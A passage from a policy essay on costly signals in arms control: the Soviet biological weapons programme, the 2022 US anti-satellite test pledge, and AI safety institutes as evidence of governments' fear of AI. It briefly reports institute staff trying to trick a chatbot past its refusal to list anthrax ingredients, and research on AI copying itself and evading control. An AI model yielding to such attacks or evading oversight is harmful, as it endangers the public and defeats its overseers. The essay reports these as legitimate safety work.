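By the separating condition, the renunciation was a poor signal of goodwill. The United States lost almost nothing by it on balance and may have gained, so an American government that cared only about its nuclear lead would also have renounced the weapons.

The renunciation might still have conveyed only that the Americans saw no military use for these weapons. But secret American field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a massive scale, and the review in Issues in Science and Technology calls Nixon's message misleading for that reason. Soviet intelligence knew of the trials, including large ones over the Pacific in the 1960s. A Soviet officer who knew the weapons had just done well in tests had some reason to look for another explanation when the Americans scrapped them.

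Moscow couldn't verify the renunciation either. Journalists could watch the army destroy its stocks, but they couldn't establish that these were all the stocks, or that research had not moved elsewhere. In August 1972 four Soviet officials, led by the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former weapons buildings that the cancer institute was taking over. The conversion had hardly begun, so they saw the place much as the army had left it. Petrovsky later complained of the visit's "superficiality". A reporter who covered it for the journal *Science* wondered whether the visitors still suspected that weapons research was going on.

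### The treaty and the secret programme

Britain, which had already given up its own biological weapons, wanted a treaty on them separate from any on chemical weapons. The Soviet Union opposed the idea at first but accepted it in 1971. According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Soviet and American negotiators then settled the final text, removing the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site inspection. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling the weapons.

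The Soviet government had already decided to break the Biological Weapons Convention when its diplomats signed it. Leitenberg dates the Central Committee's approval of an expanded weapons programme to the end of 1971. The older programme, begun in 1928, had bred dangerous strains by conventional methods. The new one would use genetic engineering to make germs that resisted antibiotics or escaped detection. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, a new organisation that posed as a civilian biotechnology enterprise but secretly reported to a directorate of the military General Staff.

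The whole Soviet programme eventually included 40 to 50 research and production sites. At least seven or eight were standby factories, which could together have begun producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order to prepare for war. By 1990 Soviet scientists had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them, but the stockpile still held only older, genetically unmodified strains.

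### Why Moscow did the opposite

In the late 1960s the Soviet biological weapons programme was producing so little that the military command considered closing it, according to Igor Domaradskij, a Biopreparat scientist whom Zilinskas cites. Some Soviet defence officials thought that growing nuclear strength had made germ weapons unnecessary, and Nixon's advisers had concluded roughly the same about American ones. Zilinskas thinks the American renunciation may have strengthened the Soviet officials' case.

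They lost the argument to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist, and General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing biological weapons programme. Ovchinnikov, a rising figure in the Soviet Academy of Sciences with access to the party leadership, wanted money for modern genetics, which Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed for decades. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly sent the Central Committee a memorandum that called new biological weapons vital to national defence. He is said, perhaps apocryphally, to have remarked that the Central Committee would never pay for ten medicines, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Smirnov had his own reasons for wanting the programme enlarged.

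Both men could argue that the Americans were secretly doing the same. Former Soviet weapons scientists have said that they had to attend KGB briefings, where officers told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to as well. The claim was false, but some evidence seemed to support it. Before 1969 the American programme had placed 288 contracts with educational institutions and 440 with industrial firms, so an observer might have thought that the army had simply moved the work out of its own buildings. In November 1970 an American army journal ran a lead article on germ weapons that would harm only certain races. In the Soviet Union such an article would normally have meant official approval, and Zilinskas suspects that Soviet officers read it that way.

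It is much harder to say whether the leaders believed any of this. The briefings show what the KGB told laboratory staff, some of whom thought the briefings were a crude appeal to patriotism. Zilinskas is confident that the most senior intelligence officials had seen enough raw reporting to know that the American programme was over, though they may not have told the people making decisions. Records from the time of the decision remain closed, and historians rely largely on interviews and memoirs by scientists in the civilian branch, who had no access to high-level discussions. Historians know of Ovchinnikov's memorandum only through a defector who heard about it from friends and never read it.

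### The American deception

American intelligence deliberately made the suspicion worse. From 1965 the FBI and the army fed the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological research to mislead its scientists. After November 1969, Leitenberg reports, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was keeping a covert offensive programme, contradicting the president's public renunciation. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Garthoff (2000) asked in *Polyakov's Run* whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever".

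The deception could have influenced the Soviet decision, since the messages arrived while Ovchinnikov was making his case. Leading historians of the subject disagree about whether it did, and their own views have varied somewhat. In their 2012 joint history, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the operation "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief, according to the Federation of American Scientists' review of the book, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that, in his judgement, the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. In 2016, Zilinskas listed six factors behind the decision and did not include the deception.

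Leitenberg relied partly on interviews with former officials and scientists, and partly on Central Committee papers that never mention the American messages. The papers are weaker evidence than they seem, because they date from 1986 to 1992, when officials had little reason to discuss what a double agent had reported 15 years earlier. But the programme's age supports his view. Soviet leaders had wanted biological weapons since 1928, and in August 1967, more than two years before Nixon's speech, they issued a secret decree on matching American chemical and biological preparations. There is therefore strong evidence that the deception took place, but little that it changed Soviet policy. Many of the people who worked in the programme probably did disbelieve the American renunciation, though for those who set the programme up, disbelief may have been mainly a convenient argument.

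Soviet intelligence found no American biological weapons programme between 1971 and 1992, but this had no visible effect on Soviet policy. An official who assumed that the Americans were cheating could take the lack of evidence as a sign that they were hiding the programme well.

### Eighteen years of concealment

Soviet planners also saw an advantage in developing the new weapons secretly, because other countries would not prepare vaccines or treatments against weapons they did not know about. Zilinskas counts the good chance of keeping the secret among the reasons for going ahead. Signing the treaty helped keep it, because the Soviet Union then appeared to have given up the weapons too. This is a severe form of the exploitation dilemma, since the restrained side did not know that its rival was exploiting it.

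Biopreparat's institutes did some real civilian work to show outsiders. Employees who needed a further explanation were told that the secret work was defensive, and only a small group had clearance to know the truth. The claim that the work was defensive was hard to disprove because defensive and offensive research involve many of the same germs and experiments. Nixon's own order had allowed American scientists to study offensive uses for defensive reasons. An inspector in either country would have had to judge what the scientists intended.

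American intelligence on the Soviet program in the 1970s was "meager and often of dubious value", in the words of the 2012 history. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and drifted over part of the city. Washington protested, and Soviet officials covered up the cause. The CIA later judged that the Soviet Union had spent a decade adding genetic engineering to its weapons research. American officials therefore had suspicions, but they had no witness from inside the program until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the main institutes, defected to Britain. The Central Committee had approved the program's expansion almost 18 years earlier.

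Even then, Soviet leaders did not admit to their biological weapons programme. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and diplomats raised it with Mikhail Gorbachev or his foreign minister as many as 15 times. Gorbachev knew about the programme and denied it. The National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes internal papers in which top officials debated how to keep it hidden. The Politburo had been discussing the programme since November 1986, when Gorbachev's halt on nuclear tests was still in force and American seismologists were working near Semipalatinsk. He may have been sincere about nuclear testing, but his openness there was a very poor guide to Soviet behaviour on other weapons. His successor in Moscow, Boris Yeltsin, finally acknowledged the programme in 1992.

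### Whether the United States lost by it

None of this proves that Nixon made a mistake. His advisers had recommended giving up the weapons because the country did not need them, and that reasoning did not depend on Soviet good faith. The United States could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, even if the Soviets had a secret arsenal. Vaccines and detectors might have protected people from Soviet germ weapons, which an American germ arsenal would not have done, and Nixon had kept the research that could produce them.

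Continuing American research would probably have given the Soviets more to copy, and might even have helped their programme. Leitenberg finds that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already visible in American work before 1969. Soviet engineers also appear to have copied the design of a small germ bomb from reports that the Pentagon had carelessly published or declassified.

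The renunciation also made it easier to agree on a treaty, though the benefits came slowly. Nixon's announcement was meant to help win Senate approval for both the new convention and the 1925 Geneva Protocol against using such weapons, but the Senate approved neither during his first term, according to a volume summary by the Office of the Historian. Once the convention was in force, a government that built germ weapons had to hide them and lie about them. When Pasechnik defected, Britain and the United States could demand that Moscow end an illegal programme, but its military laboratories were still closed to foreign inspectors in 2014.

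The argument is weaker from the viewpoint of America's allies. Soviet delivery systems could reach Alaska but not the rest of the continental United States, so Leitenberg concludes that the likely targets were China and NATO forces in Europe. Zilinskas judges that every NATO country would have been poorly prepared for such an attack. The United States could tolerate being deceived because it hardly valued the weapon it gave up and still had a stronger one. A state that gave up its most important technology on the same terms, with no inspections and a rival free to continue in secret, would take a far larger risk.

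## The American ban on destructive anti-satellite tests in 2022

On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would stop destroying satellites to test its missiles. Like Kennedy's pledge of June 1963, the commitment ruled out one kind of weapons test without a treaty, but it did not depend on what other countries did. It was far narrower than Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons and much easier for outsiders to check.

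The United States committed "not to conduct destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing", according to the White House's *Vice President Harris Advances National Security Norms in Space* (2022). A direct-ascent missile flies from the ground, a ship or an aircraft to its target without going into orbit first. A destructive test smashes an object in space and leaves debris.

Under the pledge, the United States may still keep anti-satellite missiles, build new ones and fire them at satellites in a war. It may also continue testing them against simulated targets, as the Carnegie Endowment (2022) pointed out. The pledge does not cover weapons that attack satellites by other means, such as jamming, cyberattacks or armed satellites.

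A Russian test prompted the announcement. On 15 November 2021 Russia fired a missile at Cosmos 1408, one of its own satellites, in orbit since 1982. The test surprised observers because Russia had previously fired the same system, Nudol, only at empty points in space, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *UK and South Korea Join Pledge Against Destructive ASAT Tests*. The collision produced at least 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track, and later counts came to about 1,800. The seven people aboard the International Space Station, two of them Russian, had to shelter in their spacecraft for about a day. NASA estimated that the test had doubled the station's risk from debris. The Russian foreign ministry said that the debris threatened nobody.

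### A promise that cost little

The United States had already shown that it could destroy satellites, in 1985 with a missile launched from an F-15 fighter and in 2008 with a missile-defence interceptor launched from a ship. The Secure World Foundation, a private group that tracks weapons tests in space, said that the pledge "solidifies what has been implicit U.S. policy since 2008", according to SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022).

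American forces could also keep practising. They regularly test interceptors against ballistic missiles, and a satellite is an easier target because it follows a predictable path and carries no decoys. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* argues that the United States would almost certainly not have made the pledge if it had doubted its ability to disrupt enemy satellites in wartime. The Pentagon strongly supported the pledge, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, so its planners can't have worried much that they needed destructive tests to fully trust the weapon.

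The United States also stood to gain more than most countries from a cleaner orbit, because its armed forces and economy depend so heavily on satellites. Harris made the strategic interest clear in the White House's *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Ongoing Work to Establish Norms* (2022), where she described the Russian and Chinese tests as part of an effort to deny the United States the use of its satellites. The pledge therefore did not meet the separating condition, because any American government, even one that wanted only to dominate space, would have given up little and gained much by making it.

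The pledge also bound the government only loosely. *Golden Dome*, an October 2026 article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that the pledge never became law and that any president can drop it. Congress did pass a binding limit in 1985, which barred tests against objects in space for as long as Moscow refrained from testing. The next year, President Reagan threatened to veto a bill that kept the ban. The White House fought that restriction but volunteered for a similar one in 2022, which suggests that the government had much less to lose from restraint by then.

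In December 2022 two members of Congress introduced resolutions supporting the idea, but these lapsed, and the Lowy Institute found no later bill to make the pledge binding. In July 2026 an American delegate gave a UN working group seven proposals for responsible behaviour in space, none of which mentioned the pledge.

### Who joined

Eight countries had joined the United States in making the commitment when a UN committee voted on the matter on 1 November 2022: Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The British and South Korean pledges came in October. France became the ninth around the end of November, according to Breaking Defense's *US call for halting kinetic anti-satellite tests gets boost from UN vote* (2022). The Netherlands joined on 27 February 2023. By 20 October 2023 the total had reached 37, including every member of the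 European Union. It then almost stopped growing. The Secure World Foundation's *Multilateral Space Security Initiatives* (2023, since updated) gives 38 as of 5 November 2024, and the Lowy Institute still put the number at about three dozen in October 2026.

Support at the United Nations was much wider. The United States drafted a resolution calling on all countries to make the commitment, and the General Assembly adopted it on 7 December 2022 by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions, according to the voting record in its *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022). A senior State Department official told Breaking Defense that the earlier committee vote had drawn strong support from developing countries that are often sceptical of American proposals.

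A vote for a non-binding resolution commits a country to even less than the pledge does, though, and only about a quarter as many countries have made the pledge as voted for the resolution. Foye and Rosa Hernández (2022) note in *UN First Committee Calls for ASAT Test Ban* that most countries could not carry out a destructive anti-satellite test. A promise from Switzerland, for example, therefore gives up nothing. Of the four countries that have destroyed satellites with missiles, the United States voted for the resolution, India abstained, and Russia and China voted against it.

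### What Russia and China objected to

In October 2022, Russia, China and five other governments called the proposal "a step in the right direction" but insufficient, in the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Joint statement on the initiative on undertaking political commitment* (2022). They objected that countries could still develop and manufacture anti-satellite missiles, test them without destroying anything, and use them in war. Countries that already had the weapons would gain an advantage, since nobody would have to scrap them. The governments also complained that the proposal did not define the weapons or their testing, and included no way to verify compliance.

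Critics were right about what the text omitted, and not all of them were rivals of the United States. Sri Lanka, which abstained in the committee vote, told the UN General Assembly First Committee (2022) that the text left out production, research and use. The complaint about unfair advantage is less credible, because Russia and China already had anti-satellite weapons and would have shared the advantage.

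Russia and China want a treaty that would keep all weapons out of orbit. In October 2004 Russia unilaterally promised not to be the first country to place weapons in space. By October 2025 the Secure World Foundation counted 37 countries that had made that promise, almost exactly as many as had made the American one. On the same afternoon in November 2022 that the UN committee backed the American text, it also backed the Russian pledge by 123 votes to 50, with the United States and most of its allies voting against. The Lowy Institute's article concludes that each side offers binding rules only where it gives up little that it values. Each side seems to have judged that the other's pledge gave up little.

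### What they have done since

Nobody appears to have destroyed a satellite with a missile since the Russian test. An annual threat assessment by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which The Republic of Agora (2025) republished, found no known test or use of anti-satellite missiles in the year before it appeared. This does not show that the pledge worked, because the four countries' missiles destroyed satellites only in 1985, 2007, 2008, 2019 and 2021, and a five-year gap is not unusual. Russia and China may have stopped because they had already learned what they needed from their tests.

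Russia and China have pursued weapons that the pledge does not cover. In early 2024 American officials accused Russia of developing a space-based nuclear weapon. That April Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the 1967 treaty that bans nuclear weapons in space, and China abstained, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026). American officers said in 2025 that Chinese satellites were practising "dogfighting" in low orbit.

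In late October 2026 a Chinese satellite called Shiyan-33 fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth, according to The Straits Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026). It is unclear whether the projectile hit. The test would not have broken the American pledge even if China had made the same pledge, because the weapon was fired from orbit and its target was a missile.

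The United States has moved in the same direction. It is developing space-based interceptors for Golden Dome, its planned missile-defence system, and in September 2026 it acknowledged for the first time that it had weapons in space. Asked about the Chinese test, President Trump said, "We test weapons in space."

### Why a breach would show

*U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (Arms Control Association, 2022) reported that the State Department called the American commitment "verifiable and attributable by many parties". The commitment is verifiable because a missile that destroys a satellite scatters fragments that radars in many countries can track. US Space Command counted more than 1,500 pieces on the day of the Russian test. The evidence can also last for decades. China's 2007 test created over 3,500 trackable pieces, and more than 2,500 were still in orbit 18 years later.

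The debris that makes these tests dangerous to others also makes them detectable, so a government can't secretly cause the harm the ban is meant to prevent. This largely answers the complaint about verification. The Federation of American Scientists notes that nobody disputes who carried out such tests.

However, observers cannot tell from the debris why a government fired. By some accounts, the United States destroyed its satellite in 2008 because the satellite was out of control and carried toxic fuel that might have reached populated areas. Others think it was a weapons test in response to China's test. The American pledge bans testing, so a future government could destroy a satellite, call it a safety measure and say it had kept its word. The Russian and Chinese complaint about missing definitions was fair on this point.

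The October 2026 test shows how much harder it is to monitor weapons that leave no cloud of fragments. Chinese state media had described Shiyan-33 as a scientific satellite. The public learned of the test about a month later, when anonymous sources described it to Reuters. Independent observers then found that the satellite's path matched a missile test on 31 October, but nobody has confirmed the connection (Trevithick, 2026, *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor*). Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, said China had tried to mask the operation by launching a surface-to-air missile at the same time (The Korea Herald, 2026, *China's test lifts veil on space warfare*).

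Russia's pledge about weapons in orbit has the same problem. The Secure World Foundation cites evidence that Russia may have tested such weapons in 2017, 2019 and 2021, but a satellite that can repair another can also disable it, so outsiders have to guess its purpose.

### A norm among friends, or the most one side can do

A sceptic would say that the United States built a norm among friends and told its rivals very little. The membership supports this, since most of the countries that joined were American allies that had never carried out a destructive test, and the three other countries that had tested stayed out. Even an American government bent on dominating space would have made the promise, so Moscow and Beijing had no reason to think better of American intentions.

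A defender of the pledge could reply that nobody should expect more from one side acting alone. A promise to scrap its anti-satellite missiles would have required the United States to give up much of its missile defence, because the same interceptors can do both jobs. Rivals would have learned more from that sacrifice, but they would also have gained an advantage, which is the exploitation dilemma again. The narrow pledge gave them nothing to exploit, which may be why the Trump administration has not withdrawn it.

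The defender seems right about what a country can safely promise by itself, but the sceptic seems right that rivals could learn little from such a promise. Rivals who can see that a government is keeping its promise still don't know why the government made it, or whether it would keep one that harmed its interests.

In their joint statement, Russia and China did not accuse the United States of faking its concern about debris. They had little reason to, since anyone can count American satellites and work out what the country would lose. A government that fears losing control of AI can't point to such a visible stake. Everyone would suffer if the fear came true, but a rival that doubts the danger will also doubt that the government fears it.

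### Whether AI leaves a comparable trace

Debris is good evidence of a destructive test because every such test produces it and other countries can detect it without the tester's help. Training and running dangerous new AI systems, the activity that matters most, probably produces no evidence that meets both conditions.

A promise to stop building large data centres would come closest to the anti-satellite pledge. It would be fairly easy to check, because data centres need land, power lines and cooling equipment, and satellites can photograph their construction. A promise to stop training new frontier models would be harder to check, because a data centre that is training one looks much the same from outside as one that is answering customers' questions. A freeze on construction would still let companies train new models on the machines they already had, and a leading country would give up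 far more by adopting it than the United States gave up with the satellite pledge.

The public release of a model is even easier to see, so if a government promised that its companies would not release models above some level of capability, everyone would notice a breach. Like the satellite pledge, this promise would still allow development, and companies could go on building the models they could not release. But the debris that makes an anti-satellite test harmful also reveals the test, whereas an AI system could escape control inside the company that built it, before anyone outside knew that it existed.

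Monitoring equipment inside data centres, such as the tools for tracking chip use that CSET lists among its costly signals, could fill part of the gap. Like the seismometers near Semipalatinsk, it would work only as long as the host government allowed it. Without it, foreign intelligence services might find out about a secret training run but would struggle to prove it to anyone else, which would make the run more like the Shiyan-33 test than the destruction of Cosmos 1408.

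## Government funding of AI safety institutes

Rivals can check a democracy's spending on AI safety far more easily than its training runs, because democracies publish their budgets. Britain and the United States have each set up a public institute that tests advanced AI for dangers, and China has an association that it presents as the counterpart to these institutes. It is harder to tell whether a government that funds such a body fears AI, because the institutes also do work that an unafraid government would want.

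### Three institutes and their powers

Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It is a research body inside the science ministry, and much of its work is attacking AI models to see what they will do. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) describes four specialists trying to trick a chatbot into listing the ingredients for anthrax, then turning to a custom algorithm when it refuses. The institute says it receives £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to public computing power worth over £1.5 billion. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that in October 2026 the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, almost twice its annual funding.

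The UK AI Security Institute has no legal power over AI companies. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that the institute is not a regulator and that companies let it test unreleased models voluntarily. That arrangement proved fragile in September 2026. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The White House then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) reported the reason given as "Because they're American companies". Washington reversed the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's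 testing of AI models* (2026). By then the institute had gone 17 days without assured access.

The Biden administration created the American institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and, by November 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) describes a tiny office in some disarray. One director lasted only days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. The center has stopped publishing its research, and its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

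The centre's budget is also small. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists $11 million for the 2026 financial year and a request for $28 million for 2027. In November ABC News gave the allocation as $10 million, about one-eighth of the British institute's. The centre also lacks a firm basis in law, although Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June that would write the centre into law.

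China introduced the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) shortly before an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, whereas Britain and the United States built new agencies (AI Frontiers, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*). Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and many of its leading staff have posts there. It does not seem to have published a budget or a headcount. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls its emergence a pivotal moment for frontier AI governance in China. But China still has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*.

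### A small share of AI spending

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* estimated private investment in AI companies in each country in 2024, a rough yardstick for the institutes' budgets. Figures for public funding are harder to compare with those budgets. Britain's main public research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, according to UKPOL, a website that republishes British political documents. *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026) describes one recent programme of the US National Science Foundation (NSF).

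| | Britain | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute's annual budget | £66 million (about $89 million) | $11 million | No known public figure |
| Private AI investment in 2024 | $4.5 billion | $109.1 billion | $9.3 billion |
| Budget as a share of private investment | 2% | 0.01% | Unknown |
| Budget as a share of public AI spending | 16.5% of UKRI's yearly average | 11% of the one NSF programme | Unknown |

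The American centre's real share of public spending is far below 11 per cent, because the NSF programme is only a small part of what the federal government spends on AI. The shares of private investment are also overstated, because Stanford's figures leave out what large companies such as Google spend on their own AI, and investment has grown a great deal since 2024.

These sums are small for any government, so the cost would not deter an ambitious state from funding an institute. Skilled people may be scarcer than money. The British institute has hired senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind at lower salaries than companies pay, and a country set on leading in AI might prefer to have them building models. Still, a hundred specialists are very few compared with the AI industry's workforce.

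### Why an ambitious state would pay too

A larger budget does not by itself show that a government fears AI catastrophe. The American budget request for 2027 would raise the centre's funding by $17 million, to two and a half times its previous level, while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole by about 14 per cent. The centre was evidently a priority, but the stated purpose was to speed up innovation, spread American AI around the world and secure "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors".

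Officials who privately feared AI might also have written "dominance" into the request because that argument was most likely to get the money, and a foreign analyst can't tell whether they did. The spending clearly had support from people with no obvious wish to slow American AI down. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in January that the centre could benefit from more resources, as FedScoop (2026) reported. The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), from members of Congress, argued that NIST's AI work was critical to keeping the country's "edge". OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

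Testing also produces intelligence. NIST wants the centre to analyse leading Chinese models and their vulnerabilities, which any government competing with China would find useful. In an April 2026 letter, *AI cyber threats*, the British ministers Kendall and Jarvis warned businesses that new models could do hacking work that once required rare expertise. The letter drew on the British institute's tests of Mythos, an Anthropic model. According to the law firm Wiggin, the tests found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. A government needs this information whether it fears a runaway AI or only wants to protect its banks. The US government's attempt to get its own agencies access before the British suggests that it also saw early access as valuable.

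Britain also has a commercial reason to fund its institute. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes a cluster of organisations that check and certify AI systems, which grew up around the institute and the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The cluster employs 12,500 people and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. If the institute were responsible for only 7 per cent of that sum, it would bring the country as much as it costs, though nobody has shown what its share is. The government thinks the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, and the parliamentary committee hopes that Britain will export these services and gain influence over how AI develops.

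Some of that influence would come through Inspect, the institute's free software for testing models, which several other national institutes already use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that Inspect could become the industry standard, which would give British firms an advantage because local staff already know it. The institute's grants also have a commercial aim. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million programme meant partly to raise public confidence so that more of the economy adopts AI.

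Britain builds few frontier models, so an institute is one of the cheaper ways for it to learn about other countries' models and have some say in how people use them. The United States can get much of that knowledge and influence through its own companies. Britain's larger institute budget therefore doesn't show that it fears AI catastrophe more than the United States does.

### Safety research that also advances capability

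Some safety research also improves AI products. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the preferred ones. This makes the model both safer and better at its tasks. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) uses this example to show that safety work can have "capability externalities". The paper considers whether joint work in four areas of research would advance AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or create an opportunity for sabotage.

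Evaluation, the institutes' main work, carries some of these risks. To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers use elicitation techniques, which draw out its best performance. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers have since built that instruction into their products. A test for a dangerous skill also gives anyone trying to build that skill into a model a way to measure progress. Research infrastructure has similar problems, because computing clusters and general software tools can serve ordinary AI development as easily as safety work. Bucknall and colleagues add that the extra help to AI development may be minimal, given how much infrastructure already exists.

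They judged two other areas easier for rivals to share. Verification research is the search for ways to prove claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Sharing such a method probably wouldn't help anyone train a better model. Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly record what all sides already know, though governments often use standards bodies to favour their own industries.

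A government that wanted its research budget to show that it fears AI catastrophe would therefore do better to fund verification than testing. An ambitious state might still fund verification to check on its rivals, but it would be less willing to fund methods that opened its own data centres to foreigners. Bucknall and colleagues note that a dishonest partner could help design the verification tools and hide a flaw in them that let it fake compliance. They suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people to find such flaws.

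### Delays, bad news and shared research

Defenders of the institutes could reply that they should be judged by their powers, not their budgets. An ambitious state would have much more to lose from an institute that could delay a profitable model, publish findings that hurt domestic companies or give useful research to a rival.

None of the three institutes can delay a release. The British parliamentary committee listed the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in the country's safety framework, and urged the government to fill them. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, so British officials would mainly use such a power to delay foreign products. Britain might lose early use of those products and some of the companies' goodwill, but it would give up very little lead of its own.

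In the United States, the same power would apply to the country's most successful AI companies. The Trump administration has intervened in releases, though not through the testing centre. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, July 2026) reports that the administration asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 and had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases. These restrictions may have reduced the companies' sales, but a government could also want them out of ambition, because they limit powerful hacking tools to organisations it trusts. A delay that also stopped the company and the government from using the model would be much better evidence of fear.

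The British institute publishes alarming results, but its finding about Mythos concerned an American model and embarrassed no British company. If anything, it confirmed that Anthropic had built a powerful model. The American centre is better placed to publish findings that hurt American interests, but it has gone quiet, and in August Congress began asking why. The reason may only be that it has lost staff. Critics worry that closer ties to the White House could lead it to soften its conclusions to suit the industry, while others expect those ties to bring it prominence and perhaps money. While it stays quiet, foreign governments cannot tell whether it has found anything that Washington would prefer to hide.

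The British institute comes closer to passing the test on sharing. It gives away Inspect, its testing software, so researchers in China can use it as freely as anyone else. But Britain gives up little by doing so, since Bucknall and colleagues think testing software of this general kind reveals no sensitive information, and Britain gains influence when others adopt it.

In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear explosion. This had the same weakness as a signal, because any sensible American government would have done it, however hostile it was. Both countries gained from a lower risk of accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

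The exploitation dilemma therefore applies to research as well as to pauses. A government tends to sacrifice little by sharing work that is safe to give a rival, whereas sharing the best elicitation techniques would be a real sacrifice because they could help the rival build stronger AI. Washington and Beijing would face this trade-off if they exchanged testing methods. So far no institute meets all three tests, and the one that comes closest belongs to a country with little lead in frontier AI to lose.

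### How the names look from abroad

A government can easily rename an institute, so rivals should not read much into a new name. Dropping the word "safety" may still reveal more than adopting it. A government that wanted to slow its rivals by professing fear would want to keep the word, so the Trump administration's decision to drop it in 2025 suggests that it was not trying very hard to look afraid. The renamed American centre's programme suggests the same. In March, NIST (2026) gave the centre five areas of focus, which include promoting American AI at home and abroad and tracking competition with China but do not mention losing control of AI.

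Its latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could cause more serious confusion. "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence in general, but a foreign official might reasonably think that the centre helps to build superhuman machines. Press coverage abroad has not been reassuring either. Euronews' *US-AI-Sicherheitszentrum CAISSI* (2026) reported in its German headline that the centre had no head, published no reports and was moving closer to the White House.

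The British institute was still interested in runaway AI after its renaming, and a rival would be wrong to conclude otherwise from the new name. The trade association techUK (2025) reported that human control of AI was still on the institute's agenda a few months later. The institute's own list of research topics includes whether AI systems can copy themselves and evade attempts to control them. Chinese readers may barely notice the change of name, because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security".

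The Chinese association's name also changes in translation. The Chinese version, as given in DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), puts development before safety, and the English version reverses the order. DigiChina interprets the association as China's attempt to join international discussions after other countries had formed a network of safety institutes without it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that warns of human extinction from AI, is more hopeful about Beijing and cites the association in its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The association's existence cannot show which view is right, because China would have needed such a body to join the discussions whether or not its leaders were afraid.

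## China's regulation of its own AI companies

A Chinese company must satisfy the government before it can offer a chatbot to the public. China's regulators can hold up a release, which the safety institutes in Britain, the United States and China cannot do, and the burden falls mainly on Chinese companies. CSET classes registration requirements like these as sunk costs, which could help Beijing show that it fears AI catastrophe. However, the requirements may not reflect that fear, because a one-party state also has a political reason to inspect chatbots that talk to millions of its citizens.

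### What companies must do before release

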